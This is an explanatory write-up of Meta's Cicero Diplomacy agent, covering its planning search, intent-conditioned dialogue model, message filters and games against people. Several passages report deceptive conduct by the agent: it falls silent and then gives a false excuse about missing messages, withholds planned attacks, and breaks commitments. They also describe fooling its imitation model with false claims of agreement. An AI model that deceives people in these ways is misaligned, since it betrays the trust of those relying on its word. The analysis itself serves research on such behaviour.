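In full-press Diplomacy, players tell each other what they plan to do, sometimes truthfully. Cicero's anchor policy is therefore a behavioral clone of human players that takes both the messages and the board as input, so a conversation can change both Cicero's predictions of a player's moves and its own plans. But a clone trained on conversations is very easy to fool.

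### Why the clone is gullible

In an example from *CICERO* (2022), Meta AI's post announcing the agent, a player tells the agent they are glad it agreed to move its unit out of Paris. The agent never agreed to this, and leaving Paris would be a blunder. An agent that only imitates people might leave anyway, because players in its training games wrote such messages only when they had an agreement.

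In the recorded games, the agreement caused both the message and the move. The clone learns only that the message and the move occur together. That is enough to predict what the players in those games will do, but the prediction fails when an opponent sends the message without having made an agreement.

In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their clone, playing England, assigned a probability of about 94% to convoying an army to Norway, a natural follow-up to England's opening. Russia would have much preferred the army to go to Belgium. When the researchers added a message from Russia saying "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", the clone gave Belgium 85%, even though its input included the earlier conversation, in which England had made no such agreement. Presumably it never learned to check the conversation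 for an agreement, because in the training games such thanks were nearly always genuine.

An agent also scores higher against such clones when it sends more messages. Bakhtin and colleagues simulated games with one agent among six "imitation agents", which take their orders directly from a clone that reads messages. Cicero scored 32.0% in these games, and 50.4% when it used the settings from its games with people, which make it send about four times as many messages. A single imitation agent's score rose from 14.3% to 23.6% when it also sent more messages. The content of the messages hardly mattered, since a talkative Cicero whose messages were not tied to its plans scored 52.0%. People who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies, so the clones treated a frequent writer as an ally.

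### From the clone to a list of candidates

Cicero plans at the start of each turn and again whenever it sends or receives a message. Its clone predicts the orders of all seven players from the board, recent orders and all of Cicero's conversations. The clone learned from one player's point of view at a time, because a player in a real game never sees what the others write to each other.

This clone is slow to run, and sampling from it alone would miss some strong orders that people rarely give. Cicero therefore also uses a faster policy network, which was trained through self-play and doesn't take messages as input. For each player, the program samples 30 sets of orders from the clone. It also samples up to 1,024 sets from the fast network and keeps the 30 that this network rates most likely. The clone then rates all 60, and the 35 it rates most likely become the player's candidates. The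 clone's probabilities for these candidates serve as the anchor policy.

### Why Cicero predicts players in pairs

Diplodocus runs one search over all seven players, which works in no-press games because everyone sees the same information. But if Cicero is playing Italy and privately tells Austria that it will move to Venice, a single search would let the simulated France prepare for a move the real France has not heard about.

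Cicero therefore runs a separate search for each pair of itself and another player. In the search for Cicero and Germany, for example, the anchor policies depend only on the board, recent orders and the messages these two have exchanged. The search runs 256 rounds of DiL-piKL. In each round, the fast network samples orders for the other five players, given Cicero's and Germany's orders.

This search predicts Germany's orders, and Cicero repeats it for each of the other five players. In each search, Cicero's own policy represents what that player might expect Cicero to do, given their conversation.

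The anchor strengths come from six equally likely values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. Cicero raises λ in volatile positions because the researchers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in value when the outcome is very uncertain. On the first turn, λ is ten times higher, for the same reason as in Diplodocus.

### How a lie loses weight

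The clone estimates how likely each order is after a given conversation, and the search then shifts probability toward the orders that score well for the player giving them. Cicero therefore gives a promise less weight if keeping it would hurt the player who made it, and it does this without using a lie detector during play.

Suppose England promises France that it will not attack. The promise lowers the clone's predicted chance of an attack from 50% to 10%. The table shows the prediction after the search, assuming the values stay fixed and λ takes each of its six settings equally often.

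| | Attack gains England 5 points | Attack costs England 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| No promise (clone: 50%) | 83% | 17% |
| Promise (clone: 10%) | 60% | 3% |

England's promise not to attack lowers Cicero's estimate of the chance of an attack in both cases. Cicero still predicts that an attack is more likely than not when England would gain from it, but predicts that England will almost certainly keep its promise when it has nothing to gain.

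This protection depends on the value network. If the network underestimates what England would gain by attacking, the promise will look more reliable than it is. Cicero also has little defense against a lie that fits the liar's apparent interests. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a detector that checks proposals for deception more directly. It uses Cicero's value network to compare what both players would gain from different moves, then gives the results and the messages to a classifier.

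The simulated games suggest that the search makes Cicero harder to persuade. When a single Cicero played against six others, sending about four times as many messages raised its score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A single imitation agent that did the same went from 4.5% to 4.8%. Conversation still helped, since a Cicero that neither wrote messages nor used them in planning scored 10.5% against six ordinary ones.

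Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, found little evidence that the content of Cicero's messages helps it win supply centers. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three could send messages and four could not. In each game, the three wrote ordinary English, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, gaining an estimated 0.2 supply centers over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers. Cicero's planner may therefore resist false messages partly by giving little weight to messages in general, at least when it plays with copies of itself.

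### Deals that Cicero cannot see

The separate searches produce one prediction for each of the other six players, but these players may also have made agreements with each other. Suppose Cicero is England in the earlier example, where France and Germany want an English army out of Belgium. France may attack from Burgundy or from Picardy, and Germany may support either attack. If Cicero gives each option a 50% chance and treats the two players' choices as independent, it predicts that the German support will match the French attack only half the time, even though France and Germany have probably agreed on one plan.

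To account for this, Cicero draws 1,000 combinations of orders for the other six players from the separate predictions. It then gives each combination $a_{-i}$ the weight

$$w(a_{-i}) = \frac{\pi_{RL}(a_{-i})}{\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_{RL}(a_j)}$$

where $\pi_{RL}$ is the fast network. The numerator is the probability it gives to the whole combination. The denominator is what the probability would be if each player chose independently. Combinations that players tend to coordinate on get a weight above one.

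Suppose the fast network assigns 45% probability to each of the two matching plans and 5% to each of the two mismatches. The weights are then 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 for the matches and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for the mismatches. Reweighting raises Cicero's estimate of the chance that the attack has its support from 50% to 90%, so defending Belgium becomes much more urgent.

A message from one player can also change what Cicero expects from another. If Germany accidentally reveals something that raises the chance it will support Burgundy to 80%, the reweighted chance that France attacks from Burgundy rises from 50% to 74%, even if France has told Cicero nothing.

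### Choosing Cicero's own orders

With the other players' likely orders in hand, Cicero chooses the set of orders $a_i$ that maximizes

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

The first term is Cicero's expected score against the reweighted predictions $\pi_{-i}$. In the second, $\tau_i(a_i)$ is the probability the clone assigns to those orders given Cicero's conversations. Cicero chooses a single set of orders instead of drawing one at random, so that its messages and moves can follow the same plan.

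The second term keeps Cicero's play consistent with what it has discussed when the alternatives are about equally good. If the clone gives one set of orders a 99% probability and another 1%, Cicero chooses the second only if it scores at least 1.4 points more, compared with 0.05 points for Diplodocus. Cicero has more reason than Diplodocus to do what people expect, because its allies rely on specific plans.

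Five of the six λ values Cicero uses to predict other players are higher than 0.003. As in Diplodocus, good predictions have to rely heavily on the clone, but an agent that relied on it as much to choose its own orders would copy its mistakes. In the Norway example, if the 15% not given to Belgium all went to Norway, Cicero with λ at 0.003 would stick to Norway as long as it were worth at least 0.5 points more than Belgium. With λ at 0.3, Norway would have to be worth 52 points more, so Russia's false thanks would nearly always work.

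### Three replies to a peace offer

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with a position in which Cicero, as France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to stop. Cicero proposes a truce so that England can focus on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then tried three replies from England.

In one example, England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero, playing France, moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It pulls its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

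If England answers that Cicero has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability. It keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh with its fleet.

England can also try to get more from the deal by offering to leave the Channel if France moves its armies from Kiel to Munich and from Holland to Belgium, which would empty Kiel and Holland. Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because the search finds that giving up both positions would make France too vulnerable.

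The board is the same in all three cases, so the different plans come from the messages. In the last case, a pure clone might have accepted the whole proposal, since people who reach an agreement usually carry it out. The researchers picked this single position as an illustration, so it shows how the planner works but not how often it gets such decisions right.

### Learning from coordinated play without simulating the talk

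The fast policy network and the value network are both trained through self-play, where private conversations cause another problem. In full-press games, players can coordinate their orders by talking to each other, and the value of a position surrounded by possible allies depends on how often they do. Having language models hold all these conversations during training would take an enormous amount of computation.

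Bakhtin and colleagues relied on the fact that orders in recorded games already reflect the conversations that came before them. If French attacks and German supports usually match in those games, a clone that predicts all seven players' orders together can learn this pattern without reading any messages. Seven separate clones can't learn it, because each predicts only how often its own player makes each choice.

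The method they designed, Correlated and Shared piKL (CoShar piKL), uses the joint clone as one anchor τ for all the players. The probability of a combination of orders *a* for all seven players is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\left(\sum_{i} \frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $Q_i(a_i)$ is the average score that player *i* would get from orders $a_i$. If the players' orders were independent under the anchor, this would be ordinary piKL. When they are not, combinations that people coordinate on start with a higher probability, and the scores then adjust it.

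In the Belgium example, if the anchors were separate, Germany's support would fail to match France's attack half the time. A value network trained on such games would overestimate how safe the English army is when players can talk to each other. With the joint anchor, the attack usually has its support, so the network learns that the army is in danger.

The full calculation is too large for Diplomacy, where 35 candidates for each of seven players give about 64 billion combinations. The researchers used a version that needs less computation, called Correlated Best Response. On each turn of a self-play game, it estimates the value of each player's candidates by sampling the other players' actions from the current policy network. It computes a separate piKL policy for each player, draws combinations from these policies, and reweights each one by how much more likely it is under the joint anchor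 than if the players chose independently. The policy network then learns to predict the reweighted combinations, and the value network learns from the resulting scores. This spreads piKL's repeated rounds of search over training, with one small step on each turn. The human anchor stays fixed throughout, with λ at 0.03.

The researchers compared four ways of training a value network by giving each network to a single agent. In one test, that agent played among six clones that chose their orders jointly, as if they had talked. In the other, it played in a pool of search agents that chose their orders independently. The standard errors were about one point.

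| How the value network was trained | Among six coordinating clones | In a pool of independent search agents |
|---|---|---|
| On play by separate clones | 45% | 17% |
| On play by a joint clone | 46% | 15% |
| RL-DiL-piKL, as for Diplodocus | 47% | 26% |
| Correlated Best Response, as for Cicero | 55% | 22% |

Cicero's value network was clearly the best in games with players who coordinate, while the Diplodocus method was better in games with players who don't. These results are consistent with Cicero's network having learned how much coordination is worth, and not just how to play better in general. Self-play also helped the full agent, whose score among six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8% when its value network was trained only on human games.

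### Trust over a whole game

Cicero's planner accounts for conversation only through the orders players might give on the current turn. Beyond that turn, it relies on the value network, whose inputs include the board and recent orders but no messages. Suppose France attacks England after promising peace. The network's estimate reflects the attack but not the broken promise, even though a real England might refuse to work with France for the rest of the game. The only penalty for breaking the promise comes from the λ log τ term, which is about a point even when the clone gives the betrayal a very low probability.

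Cicero can still respond to distrust once it exists. The clone reads the earlier conversation, and in the peace-offer example an angry reply was enough to make Cicero expect an attack. But when Cicero considers breaking a promise, it does not estimate how the other player's trust will change. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that modeling relationships over a whole game might let Cicero use dialogue more strategically.

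*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising behavior by AI systems, reports a habit of Cicero's that carries this risk, as described by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it. Once Cicero had decided on a move that a player would dislike, it often stopped writing to them, because its message filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plan. On the next turn it would often apologize for not having seen the player's message in time, which is probably what people in the training games wrote after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, which left Cicero better off than if it had done what they wanted. The planner had no term for the trust Cicero would lose with each new excuse, but Zijlstra says the excuse worked as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player.

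## How Cicero turns plans into messages

Cicero bases a message on two lists of orders, those it plans to give this turn and those it would like the recipient to give. A language model turns the lists into English, and a series of filters then rejects many of the resulting messages. In an example from Meta AI, Cicero plays France and its plan includes support from England for a French move into Burgundy. The language model might then write to England, "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

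### The dialogue model

Bakhtin and colleagues started with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had already learned from text on the internet. They trained it further on the 40,408 webDiplomacy games with messages, keeping 20,563 of the almost 13 million messages aside for validation. As in behavioral cloning, the network learns to predict what a person did, which here means what the person wrote. For each recorded message, training minimizes

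$$-\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, x,\, z)$$

where $y_k$ is the *k*-th token (a word or part of a word), $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it, *x* describes the situation and *z* is the intent.

The description *x* is a long text containing the sender's conversations with all six other players, recent orders, the current board, the game's settings, the time since the last message and the sender's rating on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, Cicero always sets the rating to 5, which covers roughly the top fifth of players, so that the model imitates the better ones. The model's input is limited to 2,048 tokens. In a Reddit Q&A, a member of the Cicero team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said this usually covers only a few turns of conversation. Promises from earlier in the game therefore drop out of the input.

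Without *z*, the model would write what a good player would likely write in that situation. That message might propose a move Cicero doesn't plan to make, or one the rules don't allow.

### What an intent is

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent *z* of a message as the most likely set of actions for its sender and recipient, assuming that they exchange no more messages after it arrives. The set covers the current turn and the turns that follow, up to and including the next one in which units move.

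Cicero's plans are sets of orders, so the planner can work out which orders are legal and which score well, and the language model only has to describe them. In one opening position, the researchers gave the model several different plans for England. When the plan was to convoy an army to Belgium with French and German help, the model wrote a message asking France to support that move. When the plan was to help France take Belgium, it wrote a message offering support.

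### Labeling human messages with intents

The recorded games contain messages and orders but no intents, so the researchers had to infer an intent for every message in the training data. The orders players eventually gave are a poor substitute. For example, England might ask France whether it wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. If France replies that the army is moving to Holland and England supports that move instead, England's final order doesn't match its question. Orders can also differ from messages because the sender was lying. If many intent labels had little to do with their messages, the dialogue model would learn to ignore the intent, and the planner would lose control over what Cicero writes.

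The researchers therefore trained another network, the intent model, to predict both players' orders from the board and the conversation. To keep lies out of its training data, they used an early dialogue model to estimate how likely a player was to start the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". They removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates. This method needs no labeled examples of lies, but it probably misses lies that did no visible harm.

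When labeling a message, the intent model gets only the conversation up to that message. England's question therefore gets a label in which the fleet supports the army in Belgium, whatever France says next. The program also adds two invented lines, one from each player, saying "I've entered those orders," so the intent model predicts orders as if both players had agreed to what the message proposes. A false claim of agreement could lead Cicero's clone into a bad convoy, and here the researchers use the same weakness to get better labels.

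The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages whose orders they had written down by hand. They counted a prediction as correct if it contained those orders.

| Version of the intent model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Basic network | 77% |
| Also starts from a network trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| Also adds the two lines of agreement | 93% |
| Also leaves out the turns judged untruthful | 97% |

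The last step corrected only about eight messages, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain, but the improvement over the basic network is large. The test covers messages that refer to specific orders, and provides little evidence about labels for small talk.

The dialogue model trained on all the messages, including lies. If England promises support and then attacks, a correct label shows the promised support, because that is what the message describes. The model therefore learns to write messages that fit the orders it is given, even from examples whose writers were lying.

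### Choosing an intent during a game

For its own half of the intent, Cicero uses the orders it currently plans to give.

The recipient's half is partly a prediction and partly a proposal. Cicero considers only orders that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones under each of two predictions. The first is the planner's prediction of what the recipient will do, and the second is a network's prediction of which orders people would talk about next in such a conversation. From the orders that pass both tests, Cicero picks the set that gives it the highest expected score.

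Suppose Cicero plays Italy and wants to move from Greece to Bulgaria. It predicts a 60% chance that the Austrian army in Serbia will hold, a 25% chance that it will support the Italian move, and a 2% chance that Austria will leave Trieste undefended. An undefended Trieste would be best for Cicero, but 2% is below the 6% limit. Support is likely enough and better than a hold, so Cicero asks for it.

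The planner's prediction favors orders that benefit the recipient, so Cicero can suggest a better move than the recipient had in mind, but it usually won't ask for something that helps only Cicero. The test against human conversations keeps requests within the range of the dialogue model's training data.

A network trained on human games supplies the orders for later turns in both halves of the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time and because plans for later turns are uncertain anyway.

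A separate network decides whether Cicero should write to a player. It takes the board and the conversation as input but not the intent, so it can miss a good reason to write. The top 5% of players also sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the researchers added rules that make Cicero try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years. After that, it tries to write to any player whose intent involves mutual help or an attack on a common enemy.

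### Honesty and leaked plans

Cicero's half of the intent is its real plan, so its messages should be honest about the current turn when it sends them. In the Reddit session, Noam Brown said that Cicero always gives the dialogue model the action it intends to take, but may hold back details from a player it is about to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues write that giving the model its real plan makes Cicero as honest and as good at coordinating as possible.

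Cicero can still make false statements under this rule. It plans again after every message, so it can change its plan after making a promise, and nothing requires it to tell the other player. The dialogue model can also write messages that contradict the intent it was given. Promises about later turns aren't based on planning, because the orders for those turns come from a network that imitates people. *AI Deception* (2023) argues, based on game records, that Cicero also made commitments it never intended to keep.

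A message based on Cicero's actual plan can also help an enemy. If Cicero intends to attack Russia, such a message to Russia may reveal the attack. People in the recorded games rarely warned their victims of attacks, so the dialogue model was also trained on few messages like this and is more likely to produce something odd.

In one case from the Cicero paper's opening example, the dialogue model withheld part of a plan. England intended to convoy an army to Norway and move a fleet into the Barents Sea, a threat to Russia. The message to Germany mentioned both moves. The message to Russia asked only whether it would mind an English army in Norway. Nothing in it was false, but Russia might well have answered differently if it had known about the fleet. The dialogue model won't always leave out such details, so Cicero also checks what each message might give away before sending it.

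### Filtering out nonsense

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and a single absurd one could cost it an ally. The dialogue model also tends to imitate its own earlier messages, so one bad message makes the next more likely. Bakhtin and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from flawed ones. They made the flawed messages in several ways:

- replacing a place or power with another, such as Paris with Picardy;
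- deleting up to three messages from the conversation, so that a sensible reply no longer fits;
- hiding half of a message's words and having a weak language model fill them in, without seeing the board or the conversation;
- having a weak model finish sentences that stop at a word like "because".

Some classifiers were also trained specifically on wrong numbers and misplaced negations. Cicero discards a message if its score from any of the 16 classifiers exceeds that classifier's threshold.

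Experts labeled 1,448 messages for tuning these thresholds and judged 348 of them (24%) to be nonsense. At the chosen settings, the filter caught 90% of the nonsense and rejected 63% of all messages, which means it also rejected about 55% of the sensible ones. About 6% of the messages that passed were nonsense. On a separate set of 362 messages, the filter caught 83% of the nonsense.

Rejecting a good message does little harm, because the dialogue model can write another. The greater danger is that the filter might favor bland messages like "ok", which are rarely wrong. This effect was small. The median length of all messages fell by 7.3%, but only by 1.7% among messages with at least 30 characters. In Cicero's games with people, the filter rejected 53% of messages.

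### Checking messages against the plan

Another filter removes messages that contradict Cicero's planned orders. A network that predicts orders from conversations estimates the probability of those orders before and after each message. Cicero discards a message if it lowers that probability by more than half a percentage point. For example, the filter would remove a promise to stay out of Belgium if Cicero planned to move there.

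The researchers set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from games with people, only 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the intent. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and also rejected about 240 of the other messages (24%). The 65% is a rough figure because there were so few contradictions and no separate test set. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games between copies of Cicero found that most of the rejected messages weren't clear contradictions, but that many were poor or generic and the conversation was better without them.

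Some contradictory messages still got through. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move to Venice. Later in the conversation, it told Italy, "I'm not a fan of the move to Venice," and Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### Estimating what a message will cost

The third check deals with leaks. Cicero writes eight possible messages and runs its search for each one as if it had already sent it, to predict the recipient's orders after reading that message. Cicero then calculates its expected score if it gives its planned orders and the recipient gives the predicted ones. The calculation assumes that the recipient knows Cicero's plan only through what the conversation suggests.

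Suppose Cicero plans to take Belgium from England. A message that mentions the attack makes an English defense more likely, so it gets a low score. A message about Russia might have no effect, and one that draws the English fleet north would raise Cicero's expected score. The filter can therefore favor messages that help Cicero's plan, not just ones that keep it secret.

Cicero uses this filter only if the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.7 points of the total score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The researchers chose these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. When it applies, Cicero drops the three worst messages and picks one of the others at random. Always taking the best one would have relied more heavily on small differences in uncertain estimates.

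Experts compared messages that the filter accepted with messages it rejected in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time (p < 0.05), which is better than chance, but they still often disagreed with the filter.

Some simpler rules catch repeated messages, very short ones and rude language. Standard filters for toxic language don't work well because messages like "Let's attack France" are normal in Diplomacy. Cicero also blocks about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game". People often chat about these things, but Cicero has no facts to base its answers on. Out of 1,330 unfiltered messages, 84.5% passed all these rules.

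### Do intents make the messages better?

Bakhtin and colleagues compared the dialogue model with two simpler versions. One saw the conversation, the board and recent orders but no intents, and the other saw only the conversation. Two expert players rated one unfiltered message from each version in 126 situations. The experts belonged to the research team and had picked the situations for being interesting, but they didn't know which version had written which message.

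| Model sees | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Showing the model the board accounted for most of the improvement in how well its messages fit the board. The intents mainly helped messages fit the plan. The share of high-quality messages rose by eight percentage points, but with 126 situations that difference could easily be due to chance.

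Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human messages, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The intents lowered perplexity more than the board did, but the comparison was unfair because the intent model had read each message in order to label it, so the label contained information about the message the dialogue model had to predict. The result confirms that the dialogue model uses the intent, but not that the intent improves its messages.

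In simulated games, intents didn't raise Cicero's score. Among six copies of Cicero, a version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, about an even share. Among six imitation agents, it scored 35.5%, compared with Cicero's 32.0%, but players do better against those agents by sending more messages, and the version without filters sends more. The team never tested a version without intents with people. In the Reddit session, a member of the team said that such an agent would probably frustrate players, who would quickly recognize it as an AI.

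### What an intent leaves out

Cicero's intent covers much less than a person's intention in writing a message. "Could you support me into Bulgaria?" and "Support me into Bulgaria or I'll attack you" could have the same intent, because both aim at the same orders. The intent doesn't specify the tone, the reasons to give, or whether to ask a question or mention what a third player is planning. It also adds little when a message isn't about moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues had people annotate 8,878 utterances from human games, and 4,412 contained no planned move.

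Cicero still writes such messages. Meta's project page describes it reassuring allies, discussing strategy and making small talk. The dialogue model learned all this from people, and the planner doesn't choose it. The value filter can favor a friendlier message only if the friendliness changes the recipient's predicted orders for this turn. The researchers also steered the tone of the first message of a game by adding two expert-written messages to the conversation for the model to imitate. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the resulting message 73% of the time.

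Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents, including ones that specified a tone or third parties' actions. They decided against them because such intents are harder to infer from human messages and harder for the planner to choose, and because unusual combinations could take the language model outside its training data. They acknowledge that this choice limits Cicero's ability to reveal information strategically, ask questions or explain its actions.

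The labeling problem may be easier to solve now. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 webDiplomacy games with eight negotiation tactics. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of experts. Discussing moves correlated most strongly with gaining supply centers in the same year (0.24), which suggests that Cicero's intents cover the most important tactic. But the correlations were nearly as strong for building rapport (0.20), giving reasons (0.18) and sharing information about other players (0.18). These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains. Players who write more use more of every tactic, and a player who is doing well may have more allies to write to.

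Choosing among richer intents remains difficult. Cicero's planner can compare two sets of orders, but it has no direct way to compare an apology with a threat. It is easy to ask a general language model for a style of persuasion, but not to work out which style is best. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tested general language models in full-press Diplomacy, simply told a model playing France to win over its enemies with reason.

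The narrow definition does have a practical advantage, because anyone with access to Cicero's logs can compare its plans with its messages and moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the logged intents to make this comparison in Cicero's games with people. To get the same information from the human players, the researchers had to ask them to enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation.

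## Cicero among human players

From August 19 to October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a league of "blitz" Diplomacy on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate before each turn. A game without a winner stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908, and points were divided by sum-of-squares scoring. These limits kept games to about two hours.

### The league results

Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game, 21-player tournament within the league.

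Cicero was clearly stronger than the field, but its exact rank is less certain. Diplodocus's scores against people had a standard error of four points over 50 games. If Cicero's results varied as much, its standard error over 40 games would be between four and five points. The tournament is weaker evidence because it ranked players by their best three of up to six games, which favors people who play often. Only six participants played five games or more.

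### What the format tests

With five minutes for six private conversations, players have less than a minute for each. The league therefore mostly tested whether Cicero could quickly agree on concrete moves, which its intents are built for. It did not test long arguments, or how Cicero performs when two players have time to compare what it told each of them. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure, and the fact that people make similar mistakes, helped to hide Cicero's contradictions and blunders. They expect longer negotiations to be harder for it.

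Because the games had a fixed end date, everyone knew which turn was the last, and nobody could punish a betrayal after it. A player whom Cicero betrayed early had at most 16 movement turns to retaliate. The site hid usernames during games, so players could not easily carry a grudge into the next one. Cicero's planner does not estimate how much trust Cicero will lose by breaking a promise, and this format kept that loss small. Because the games ended early, the league results also provide little evidence about whether Cicero could turn a lead into an outright win in a long game.

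### Why the opponents did not know

WebDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against one. Bakhtin and colleagues say this was because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and because they expected players who knew about it to try to identify it and treat it differently. In their earlier no-press experiments, several players had said that they tried to identify the agent in order to attack it.

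After the experiment, the researchers told all participants about Cicero, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and gave them a way to contact the team. In the same paper, they discuss the danger that such agents could manipulate people, and mention requiring disclosure of bots in commercial and political settings as one possible safeguard.

No player wrote a message during the 40 games indicating that they thought Cicero was an AI, though one voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game. This is good evidence that Cicero did not stand out, but a weak test of whether people could have detected it, since they had no particular reason to look.

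### Games with players who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran 24 games in which the players knew they would face an AI. Each game had two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. People took 69 seats and Cicero took 99. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns.

Players guessed throughout the game which of their opponents were AIs. The researchers scored these guesses with an F-score, which combines the share of accusations that were right with the share of Ciceros that players found. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. About two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so a player who called everyone an AI would have scored about 0.8. The final score is therefore weak support for Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion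 that people can reliably identify Cicero. Stronger evidence is that people who had played against Cicero before spotted it better than newcomers did, apparently because they had learned something about its style.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games even if it had played no better than the people. It also finished with more supply centers on average than people playing the same country.

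| Country | Average centers, people | Average centers, Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Some of these averages come from few games; people played England only five times. The setup may also have favored Cicero. Its planner models the other players as human-like players who look for good orders, and it probably predicts copies of itself better than it predicts people. A person at a table with four Ciceros is in a position a little like SearchBot's among six DORAs. The results support the league's finding that Cicero is a strong player, but they don't reliably measure how much stronger it is than people.

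### Comparing messages with moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues studied whether players did what they said they would do and whether they persuaded others. They trained a parser to turn English messages into a formal description of the moves being discussed. If England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, for example, the parser should record both the support and the German move. The program then compares this record with the orders each player planned before the negotiation and the orders they finally gave.

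If England suggests that Germany move to Sweden, and Germany agrees but then does something else, the program counts a *broken commitment*. If Germany had planned to go to the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England's suggestion, the program counts a successful *persuasion*.

The parser makes mistakes. In one conversation, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if it lost Serbia. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia and then counted the promise as broken. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 broken commitments. The program caught 20 of them but also wrongly flagged 19 other messages, so about half of its detections were false. It did better on persuasion, where 81% of the cases it found were genuine.

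| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The first conclusion depends on whether broken commitments are counted per message or per seat. Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, so Cicero's rate per message is lower. Per seat, the program flagged nearly the same number of broken commitments, 1.3 for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

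People succeeded in persuading other people about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero's design may explain part of this gap. It requests orders that the recipient is already fairly likely to give, and a request does not count as a success if the recipient had planned the move anyway. People may also have discounted Cicero's messages because they suspected that it was an AI. They labeled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3%), compared with 45 of their messages to each other (about 2.0%). The researchers think people lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge.

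In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs, and 14% agreed. About 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, but 17% said the same of the AIs.

### How much came from planning

Most of the evidence points to planning as the main source of Cicero's strength. In the games among seven Ciceros described earlier, the content of the messages made no measurable difference to the number of supply centers. Cicero also won against people despite being only half as persuasive as they were. Diplodocus, which sends no messages, averaged 26% to 27% against people in no-press games, about the same as Cicero's score in the league. The scores are not directly comparable because the fields and rules were different, but they show that planning alone can produce such a lead when nobody talks.

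Cicero might not have done as well if it had stayed silent while everyone else talked. In Meta's simulations, a Cicero that sent no messages and ignored those it received scored below an even share against six ordinary copies of Cicero. People would probably treat a silent neighbor worse than those copies did, but neither study tested a silent Cicero in games with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten games in which Cicero could write only about moves, to see whether it would still win as often.

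Talking also clearly helped Cicero in individual cases. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero played France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey also claimed. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When the other player called these targets impossible, Cicero named the fleet moves that would make Rome reachable, and the player gave in. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this example to show a success, so it can't be used to estimate how often Cicero persuades other players this way.

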